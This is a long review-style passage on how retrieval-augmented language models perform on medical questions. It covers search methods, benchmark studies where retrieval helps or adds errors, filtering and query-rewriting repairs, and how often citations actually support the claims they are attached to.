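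cosine(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per vector, q = (3, 4) and p = (4, 3) give (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while changing p to (4, −3) gives 0. A high cosine often means only that two texts share a topic, so a passage warning people with deep vein thrombosis against contraceptives that contain oestrogen might have a high cosine with the codeine question.

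Vollmer and colleagues merged the two lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search and adding them up. Suppose the contraceptive passage ranked first in the vector search and tenth in the keyword search, while the passage on codeine's contraindications ranked third in both. The contraceptive passage would get 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307 points and the codeine passage 2/63 = 0.0317, so the codeine passage would rank higher in the merged list.

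A reranker then scores how well each of the top 20 passages matches the question. Because it processes the question and passage together, it has a better chance of detecting that a passage is about the wrong drug, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection. The five highest-scoring passages go into the prompt. In this pipeline, they included 92% of the passages needed to answer the questions.

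Some newer systems search more than once. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant called CORA in which a separate model judges whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three searches in total. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes a system that searches a radiology reference site separately for each possible diagnosis, and reports consistently better accuracy in a test of 25 models on 104 questions. In the codeine example, a second search for "codeine contraindications" would be more likely to find the list than the original question, because half of that question is about clots.

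With the list in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini might answer "False" and cite the passage number. A reader could then open the passage and see that it doesn't mention clots. But the model generates the citation token by token, like the rest of the answer, so the citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage. Physicians who checked the passages that CORA cited judged that 60.6% of them supported its answer.

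### The first large test

Li and colleagues' near-perfect scores on single facts came from searching the same facts they had used to write the questions. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, MIRAGE, with 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets. MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, a broad academic test, consist of exam questions. PubMedQA and BioASQ contain questions about research findings. Xiong and colleagues removed PubMedQA's abstracts, so the search software had to find them. They gave the software only the question and not the answer options, which a real user wouldn't provide.

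Six models from 2023 and early 2024 answered the questions with and without 32 retrieved passages, reasoning step by step both times. The table shows their average percentage accuracy across the five question sets, followed by the change in percentage points on each kind of question, calculated from the study's results.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change on exam questions | Change on research questions |
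|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.4 | 80.0 | −2.2 | +19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 71.6 | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 61.4 | 69.5 | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.2 | 53.4 | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Meditron 70B | 57.0 | 60.2 | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 52.4 | 52.9 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

All six averages rose, and GPT-3.5 with retrieval came close to GPT-4 without it, but most of the improvement came from the research questions. On PubMedQA, where guessing would score 33%, GPT-4 rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. The software ranked the right abstract first for about 80% of these questions, so the models usually received it. This is good evidence that retrieval can supply a missing fact when the collection contains it, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions that no single document answers.

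The averages also make retrieval look more effective because they give each question set equal weight, although the two research sets contain only 15% of the questions. If every question counted equally, GPT-4's gain would shrink from 6.5 points to 0.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.9 to 5.5.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that useful passages are hard to find for exam questions, which describe a patient and leave the candidate to work out which details matter. They could not check this directly, because nobody had labelled which passages answer those questions.

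In a comparison of document collections using GPT-3.5, PubMed, with 23.9 million abstracts, was the only single source that raised average accuracy, to as much as 70.3%. Combining it with Wikipedia, 18 textbooks and the clinical reference articles in StatPearls gave the best average, 71.6%. But the best collection varied by test. Textbooks gave the highest score on MMLU's medical questions, a gain of 3.8 points, and StatPearls gave the highest on MedQA, a gain of 2.4. Both contain little about individual studies, and with either of them accuracy on BioASQ fell from 74% to about 60%.

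The choice of search method mattered less. With the combined collection, accuracy averaged about 70% with either BM25 or MedCPT, a vector search model trained on PubMed users' searches. Adding passages, up to about 32, improved accuracy on exam questions. For PubMedQA, one passage was enough, and adding more lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worst when the relevant passage was in the middle of the retrieved text.

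*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026), a follow-up, found much the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-4o. Its 14,816 test items, in English and Chinese, include the five kinds of question in MIRAGE. On those five, retrieval raised GPT-4o's average from 80.2% to 85.2%, but PubMedQA accounted for more than four fifths of the gain. Accuracy on MedQA rose by 2.8 points, while scores on MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU fell by less than one point.

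Li and Zhu also had GPT-4 compare written answers to questions like those patients ask. It rated GPT-4o's answers as more useful with retrieval but less readable. They write that retrieval also improved the answers' medical knowledge, but in their table GPT-4o's knowledge rating drops from 1,062 to 696 with retrieval. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong, so this part of the study is weak evidence for or against retrieval.

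### Clinical questions, with and without retrieval

Doctors usually want an explanation or a recommendation rather than a multiple-choice answer. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on such requests in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*. They wrote 100 fictional consultations about iodinated contrast media, the dyes that make blood vessels and organs show up on CT scans. Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, answered each one with and without four retrieved passages.

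One radiologist, who did not know which system had written each answer, found hallucinations in 8% of the answers written without retrieval and in none of those written with it. The study counted as hallucinations statements that were clinically wrong or contradicted guidelines and could change a patient's care, including a missing contraindication. For one three-year-old weighing 15 kg, the model recommended 5 to 10 mL of contrast medium without retrieval and a weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL with it.

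Even with no hallucinations in 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The conditions also favoured retrieval, because the collection had only 66 passages, which covered the same narrow subject as the test questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the passages and two radiologists edited them. Three small commercial models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no hallucinations even without retrieval, and on average the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. So retrieval brought a weak model closer to stronger ones, but the study doesn't show that it would have helped the stronger ones.

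Vollmer and colleagues asked five models 50 questions, with and without retrieval from their oral cancer guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each answer with a reference answer, without knowing whether the model had used retrieval. It flagged an answer for hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or included made-up specifics. It flagged 42% of the answers without retrieval and 4% of those with it. GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%, so even a strong model benefited in this test. GPT-5's accuracy rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by only 0.3, which could be due to chance, while Mistral Small 3.2's rose by 0.94.

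Part of the drop in hallucinations might come from shorter answers. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words instead of 484, which left less room for mistakes. But if errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, the shorter length would have reduced the hallucination rate only to about 26%, so something else must explain most of the improvement.

The judging is a bigger worry. Three surgeons also rated the answers. They weren't supposed to know which ones had used retrieval, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the surgeons' expectations may have influenced their ratings, and that Claude's close agreement with them doesn't rule out the same bias. The hallucination counts also varied widely. In an earlier round, the surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while Claude later found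 them in 36%.

The reference answers came from the same guideline that the models searched, so an answer based on another country's guideline might count as a hallucination even if a doctor there would accept it. The result clearly shows that retrieval makes models follow the supplied guideline, which is what a hospital would usually want, but the rate of medically false statements may have fallen less than the measured hallucination rate.

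Chanda and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in dermatology, with GPT-5 and four open models. They drew 4,855 questions mostly from MedQA and MedMCQA, and wrote another 998 from case reports published in 2025 or later, after the training cutoffs of all five models. The exam questions had fixed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' free-text diagnoses for the new cases.

| Model | Gain on exam questions (points) | New cases, without retrieval | New cases, with retrieval |
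|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% | 65.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.4 | 51.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5% | 60.2% |

The result on the new cases is more impressive because the models searched only case reports from 2004 to 2024. They could not find the report behind the question, as they could with PubMedQA, and had to use reports of similar patients instead. Gemma 3 gained nearly 23 points, while GPT-5 gained about three.

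These figures cover fewer than half of the questions. Chanda and colleagues compared the systems only where the model that ran the searches rated the retrieved text sufficient, which left 2,207 exam questions and 437 new cases. The results therefore don't show how accurate the answers would be for the other 56% of the new cases, where a real system would have to answer from weaker evidence or decline.

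### Restricting the sources

A model that searches the open web may retrieve a blog as easily as a guideline. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested whether restricting the search to approved sites makes a difference. In March 2025, they put 130 neurology questions to three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant. Each version answered every question four times using the whole web and four times using only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals.

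Two neurologists scored 3,640 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. The answers included those from OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical professionals.

| System | Correct with the open web | Correct with approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence, which searches only biomedical literature, got 82% right. Both columns in the table show results with retrieval, so the study measures the effect of better sources, not retrieval.

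For the basic version, the link between an answer's sources and its rating fits this explanation. When Sonar cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site or blog, the answer's odds of a better rating were half as high. When it cited the Academy or one of its journals, they were about twice as high. The most capable version's ratings did not clearly depend on its sources, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor ones.

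The restriction worked partly because Masanneck and colleagues had based the questions on the Academy's guidelines and then limited the search to sites that publish those guidelines. A hospital can do the same for topics that its chosen guidelines cover, but a patient with an unexplained symptom doesn't know which society's website to search. The restriction cut Sonar's outright wrong answers by about a third. It hardly changed the number of outright wrong answers from the two stronger versions, whose gains came mostly from answers that had been partly right.

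### When doctors check the citations

A doctor who can read the source might catch the errors that remain. Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, running on Llama 4 Scout, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

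Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, or answers from the same model without retrieval, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the supplied text. Some physicians might also have corrected themselves just by rereading the question.

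CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage in its citations, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But apparent support also made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. When physicians who had started with the right answer saw a wrong one from CORA, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no support for CORA's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported it.

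These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, but the difference is large enough to suggest that showing a source is not a sufficient safeguard. A passage about the right disease and drug can look like support without establishing the claim. For instance, if GPT-4o-mini repeated its codeine mistake and cited the contraceptive passage, a hurried reader would find both "contraindicated" and "deep vein thrombosis" in that passage.

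### How far the results can be compared

Basu and Huynh's review reports that retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30% to 50%. The reduction was 100% in the contrast-media study and about 90% in the oral cancer study. These larger reductions don't show that retrieval has recently become more effective, because the studies defined hallucinations differently. Wada and colleagues counted missing contraindications, Vollmer and colleagues counted contradictions of a reference answer, and the 18 retrieval studies in the review used various definitions. Basu and Huynh did not pool the results because the studies differed too much, and they rated most of the 44 studies in their review as moderate in quality.

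Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies up to May 2026 to see how researchers test retrieval-augmented models in health care. Only 30% tested the search separately from the answer, so in most of the others a reader can't tell whether an error arose because the search missed the right passage or the model misused it. Only 26% checked whether answers were faithful to the retrieved text, and 14% did so in fine detail, for example claim by claim.

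People judged the answers in 94 of the studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the judges agreed. Language models judged the answers in 41, and only 15 of those reported any measure to control the judge's bias. Almost nine in ten studies took place entirely outside clinical work. Ranking retrieval systems by the hallucination rates in their papers would therefore be a mistake. Comparisons that change only one thing, such as running the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, are more reliable, although the size of the difference still depends on the questions, the documents and the judge.

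### Faithful answers that leave things out

Questions about an individual patient require retrieval, because training on public text cannteach a model that patient's history. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, built a test from the records of 68 patients at Stanford Health Care, who had a median of 400 clinical notes each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting the patient, along with reference answers based on the earlier notes. Physicians reviewed the questions and answers, and 508 questions remained.

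Nine models answered questions under five set-ups. Two filled the prompt with the most recent notes, two retrieved relevant passages using BM25 or vector search, and one let the model run its own searches. Cahoon and colleagues split the answers into separate facts and used a language model they had validated to compare those facts with the reference answers.

The models' main failure was omission, and they rarely made things up. In a sample of 50 answers from different models and set-ups, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to the record. But fact recall, the share of the reference facts that an answer included, ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. Even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most recent notes, left out more than a fifth of the reference facts.

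The missing facts could affect care. A doctor admitting a patient with pain in the upper abdomen might ask about previous pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes linked to alcohol in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase level was normal. Lipase is an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis. Everything in the answer matched the record, but the omission made another attack look more likely than the full history did.

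Some omissions reflect reasonable differences over what to include. Cahoon and colleagues sampled 100 questions and found other valid interpretations for 87 of them. Scoring each answer against whichever reference suited it best raised recall by 0.12 on average. This probably overstates the correction, since picking the best of several scores always raises the result, and many omissions remained even so. The scoring also gives a trivial detail the same weight as a drug allergy, so a recall of 0.78 doesn't measure how much important information was missing.

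Searching the record reduced some of these omissions. Vector search matched or exceeded the recall of the set-up that filled the prompt with recent notes, while processing 69% fewer tokens. It helped the weakest model most, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's recall by 0.18. For 63 questions, some of the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. Recall on those questions dropped when the models had only the recent notes, but showed no significant drop when they could search.

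Under every set-up, recall was lower for questions that required information from several hospital visits than for questions that a single source could answer. The difference was 0.12 with recent notes, 0.13 with vector search and 0.20 when the model ran its own searches. A search for "pancreatitis" readily finds notes that confirm the diagnosis. An admission for similar pain with normal lipase may match the query less well, but it could matter more to the doctor deciding what is wrong this time.

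## The case that retrieval as usually built adds errors

Xiong and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that the search rarely found useful passages for exam questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had experts judge the retrieved passages. The experts found most of them irrelevant, and the models' answers were slightly less accurate and less complete with retrieval than without it.

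To test retrieval as developers usually build it, the researchers, most of them at Yale, reviewed 29 papers on medical systems and copied the common choices. They used the MedCPT search model to search Xiong and colleagues' combined collection, to which they added 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, answered 200 questions twice, once with the 16 top-ranked passages and once without any. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation platform, and half were in the style of the US licensing exam.

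Each question had a reference answer, divided into statements. In total, 1,925 statements were "must-have", meaning that a correct answer to the question had to include them. For the codeine question, one would be that a clot does not rule out codeine. Human annotators had picked the must-have statements for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o picked them for the exam questions.

Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements. About 57,000 were about whether a passage supported a must-have statement or whether a model's reference came from it. Another 15,970 were about whether a statement in an answer was true, and 7,700 were about whether an answer included a must-have statement. The nine experts who judged the answers were all doctors in specialist training.

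### Where the useful text is lost

A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one must-have statement. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 for each question, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. The search did worse on exam questions (15% of passages relevant) than on patients' questions (28%).

Sending the model only the top-ranked passage would not have solved the problem, because that passage was irrelevant for 82% of the exam questions and 63% of the patients' questions.

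Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the must-have statements. For the other two thirds, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, as they would have without retrieval. The definition of relevance is strict, though, because it excludes passages that only help a model recall a fact.

The models then had to pick out the useful passages. Kim, Sohn and colleagues judged how well they did this from the references each model gave. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available to it. For Llama, 43% of the cited passages were relevant, and it cited 28% of the relevant ones available. Passages picked at random would have been relevant 22% of the time, so both models did better than chance. Even so, GPT-4o cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones, with averages of 2.6 and 1.8 per answer.

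By this stage, the share of must-have statements backed by a passage the model had received and cited was nearly ten points below the original 33%. Citations are an imperfect measure of use because a model can draw on a passage without citing it.

### What happened to the answers

The table shows how retrieval changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
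| Answers with no false statements | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

In the largest drop, the share of GPT-4o's answers free of false statements fell from 68% to 62%, or 12 answers out of 200. Answers averaged about 20 statements, and one false statement failed the whole answer, so a few disputed judgements could account for much of the drop.

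The experts often disagreed about what was false. Two experts judged each of 972 statements, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kim, Sohn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still reliable because the same expert judged all four answers to a question. This removes differences in strictness between experts, but one expert can still judge similar statements inconsistently. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so a second run could have given a different gap.

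Multiple-choice accuracy can be scored without relying on anyone's judgement. On the full set from which the exam questions came, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% with retrieval, and Llama's fell from 49.4% to 45.8%. These results suggest that retrieval did not improve GPT-4o's answers and made Llama's somewhat worse.

Some of the errors are easy to trace to the retrieved text. When asked whether poison ivy spreads from person to person, Llama received passages about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and described the character. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness if they answered without retrieval, but the length of the flu season if they answered with it.

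Other errors came from sound medical text that didn't fit the question. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly said that 28 ng/mL was a normal level of prolactin, a hormone that stimulates milk production. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 for a different context. It also said that 400 mg was the safest single dose of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard dose, but that doesn't make it the safest.

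Irrelevant passages seem to have reduced Llama's accuracy more than GPT-4o's. When Llama cited a relevant passage for a statement, the statement was true 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. This doesn't prove that the irrelevant passages caused the errors, because questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to answer.

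A better comparison uses the must-have statements that none of the 16 passages supported. Llama included 51.3% of these in its answers without retrieval but only 44.8% with it, so it left out facts it had previously stated. GPT-4o's share fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. The most likely explanation is that the retrieved text drew the answers towards other subjects.

Among statements that a passage supported and the model cited, the share included in answers rose from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama and from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o. Part of this rise comes from how the researchers sorted the statements, because a model is more likely to cite a passage for a fact it has put in its answer.

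### One guideline, 28 questions

Restricting the search to the right document does not guarantee better answers. Dental work can cause infective endocarditis, a life-threatening infection of the heart's inner lining or valves, by letting bacteria into the blood. The American Heart Association recommends a preventive dose of antibiotics for the patients at highest risk.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis in Dental Procedures* (Rewthamrongsris, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2024) tested models closed-book in mid-2024 on 28 true/false statements based on the Association's 2021 guidance. In spring 2025, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2025) gave three of those models the same statements with passages retrieved from that guidance. Each test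 ran every statement five times, with and without an opening line telling the model it was an experienced dentist. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Closed-book, "dentist" line | With retrieval, "dentist" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.9 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

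Without the opening line, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of the three models. The drops were about two statements out of 28 per run, and neither is statistically significant. The developers could also have changed the models in the months between the tests. This is weak evidence that retrieval did harm. It is more surprising that retrieval didn't help much, since the researchers had based every statement on the document that the software searched.

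They suggest that the models had already learned this widely cited guidance in training, leaving retrieval little to add. They also point out that it puts its most important recommendations in tables, which are hard to search as plain text. The software cut the document into 117 passages of about 1,000 characters. One of the test statements was that coronary stents are a reason to give antibiotics before dental work, which is false. If a cut separated a list of conditions that don't need antibiotics from its heading, the passage could look like a list of conditions that do. That this happened is conjecture, but a similar cut could affect any guideline with long tables.

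The researchers also tested seven newer models with retrieval. Without the opening line, DeepSeek Reasoner did best, at 83.6%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring counted expressions of uncertainty as wrong answers, so some of Claude's wrong answers may have been cases where it declined to answer because the retrieved passages didn't settle the question.

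A score like 83.6% also doesn't show which mistakes a model made. *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026), a letter to the journal, notes that withholding antibiotics from someone with an artificial heart valve is far more dangerous than giving an unnecessary dose to a low-risk patient. The test gave both errors the same weight.

### When retrieval breaks even

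Retrieval can improve some answers and spoil others, so its overall effect depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose a model's closed-book accuracy is a, its accuracy with a good passage is g, and its accuracy with a bad passage is b. If the search finds a good passage for a share s of the questions, then:

accuracy with retrieval = s × g + (1 − s) × b

This is higher than a when:

s > (a − b) / (g − b)

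The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy (a) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| With a good passage (g) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| With a bad passage (b) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Share of good passages needed to break even | 25% | 58% |

The same search engine can help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. A good passage adds 15 points to the weaker model's accuracy but only 5 to the stronger model's, which was already close to the maximum. If the search finds a good passage for 40% of the questions, the weaker model's accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, while the stronger model's falls from 92% to about 90%.

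The calculation assumes that closed-book accuracy is the same for questions that get good passages and questions that get bad ones. But well-documented facts are probably easier both to find and to recall. Suppose the weaker model, working closed-book, correctly answers 90% of the questions that would get good passages and 80% of the others. Good passages then raise accuracy by only 5 points, bad ones still lower it by 5, and the break-even share of good passages rises from 25% to 50%.

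Some of Kim, Sohn and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4o answered 92.2% of MedQA questions correctly without retrieval, and its accuracy fell whether it received one passage or 32. Llama answered 52.8% of MedMCQA questions correctly without retrieval and improved with every number of passages they tried. But weak models don't always gain. Llama lost accuracy on MedQA, and retrieval did not significantly improve a 4-billion-weight model in a separate trial.

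Developers have since replaced both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Current models contain more knowledge, so a good passage helps them less. They may also be better at ignoring a bad passage, as GPT-4o was better than Llama, so retrieval could help them even with a smaller share of good passages. The net effect has to be measured for each model, for instance by running a few hundred of a hospital's own questions with and without retrieval.

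### Two repairs

Finding good passages more often, or reducing the damage from bad ones, would make retrieval more likely to correct at least as many errors as it adds. Kim, Sohn and colleagues tried one method for each approach.

To reduce the damage, they filtered the passages before the model saw them. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements to answer "Yes" or "No" for each passage. If the filter removes every passage, the model answers closed-book, so accuracy should return to a instead of falling to b.

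The trained filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. A set of 16 contained on average 3.5 relevant passages and 12.5 irrelevant ones, which the filter would reduce to about 2.3 and 1.6 at those rates. Training mattered, because GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages when it did the same job without training on the experts' judgements.

To find good passages more often, the researchers had the model answer the question step by step, then used that answer as the search query instead of the original question. An exam question may describe a patient's age, job and symptoms without naming the disease. The draft answer usually names the disease and its treatment, and a useful passage is likely to contain those words. When a patient asks a short question, the draft adds medical terms that the patient left out.

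On MedQA, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, though the researchers' own filter, not the experts, judged relevance. The method could also make a mistake look better supported. For example, if GPT-4o-mini drafted an answer stating that codeine promotes clotting, the search would look for text about codeine and clotting.

The table shows Llama's percentage accuracy on five multiple-choice exams. The last four columns use 16 passages before any filtering. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and MedXpertQA contains specialist-level questions.

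| Exam | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | Filtering | Rewriting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

The repairs made the most difference on MedQA, where they turned a loss of 1.2 points into a gain of 9.0. With both repairs, Llama beat its closed-book score on all five exams, though only barely on MMLU-Pro.

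The researchers' headline gains for Llama are larger, at up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. These figures compare the repaired system against Llama without retrieval, using whichever of six passage counts worked best. On MedMCQA the best count was 32, at which standard retrieval already gained 9.2 points, so the repairs added only 2.8 of the 12.0.

GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It didn't improve on the other three exams, where its closed-book accuracy was already between 86% and 93%. Choosing the best of six results makes a chance improvement more likely, so the evidence for GPT-4o is weaker than the evidence for Llama.

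Changing the search engine alone did not help as much. The researchers replaced MedCPT with BM25 keyword search and then with a newer embedding model from Alibaba, and none of the three was consistently best. They tested the repairs only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether filtering and rewriting would also have reduced the false statements in the models' written answers.

### Whether a citation supports the statement

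Citations help readers catch errors only if the cited sources support the statements. Researchers measure that support in several ways.

*MedCite* (2025), a system for adding citations to medical answers, uses two measures. Citation recall is whether the sources cited for a statement together support it, and citation precision is whether each source supports it alone. Suppose a model writes that codeine is unsuitable for people with acute asthma or a blocked bowel, and cites one source about asthma and another about the bowel. Together the sources fully support the statement, but each supports only half of it. The physicians who checked *MedCite*'s citations read only the abstracts of the cited papers, so a fact found only in a paper's main text would have counted as unsupported.

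The best-known measurements come from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). Wu, Wu and colleagues used language models to build an automated checker, SourceCheckup, and ran it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support.

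GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. These statements seem to cluster in particular answers, perhaps those for which the search found little. If they were spread at random over answers of five statements each, about 83% of answers would contain at least one.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported that the automated checker agreed with physicians 88% of the time. It also found that search access stopped models from inventing web addresses, but the models still cited real pages that didn't support their statements.

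Newer systems have the same problem. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google and collected its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. An automated classifier compared each cited statement with the pages it cited and judged 47.1% of them supported. The classifier was stricter than people, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7%. The correction relies on 100 statements that the researchers checked by hand, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 45% and 69%.

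One of the unsupported statements was an instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Another 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

That estimate leaves out statements that had no support in the readable pages but cited at least one other page that could not be opened. The classifier's original figure of 47% would fall to 39% if all of these statements were unsupported and rise to 56% if all were supported.

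The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. Agnoli and colleagues could therefore compare the support for an answer's statements with the answer's quality, and they found no relationship. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. On shorter questions, which are closer to ordinary searches, better-supported answers scored only very slightly higher.

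Gemini may have relied mostly on its weights, or the system may have written the answer first and then looked for pages to match. The cited pages may also have been outdated or at odds with medical consensus, so following them closely would not have improved the answer. The researchers can't tell these explanations apart because they had no answers from Gemini without retrieval. Whichever is right, readers can't judge an overview's accuracy by how well its cited pages support it.

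Accurate citation is harder for research questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on unsolved biomedical questions. Of the 4,649 citations that pointed to a real publication, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, so the rate depends on the judge. Software that checks only whether a reference exists would have passed all of these citations.

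### Requiring a citation for every claim

Developers often tell a model to cite a source for each claim, hoping this will keep it to the supplied text. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, tested such a prompt on 500 MedQA questions with six open models of 8 to 35 billion parameters, supplying five textbook passages for each question.

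With the strict prompt, 87% to 88% of the sentences in answers from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 still counted as unsupported. Some models also cited passages that didn't exist. A prompt that asked for long clinical reasoning raised the share of unsupported sentences to between 95% and 100%. Pawlik and Deniziak nevertheless recommend the strict prompt as the safest of those they tried, because it shows where a claim is supposed to come from.

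The software behind the 87% to 88% figure compared the letter patterns in each sentence with those in the passages and marked the sentence as unsupported if the similarity was below a fixed threshold. This makes the figure a poor measure of missing support, and it doesn't measure how many statements were false. A correct paraphrase can fail the test because it uses different words, while "codeine is not contraindicated" can pass when the passage says "codeine is contraindicated", because the two share nearly all their letters. The study therefore shows that the models didn't stick closely to the wording of the passages, but not whether the strict prompt made their claims better supported.

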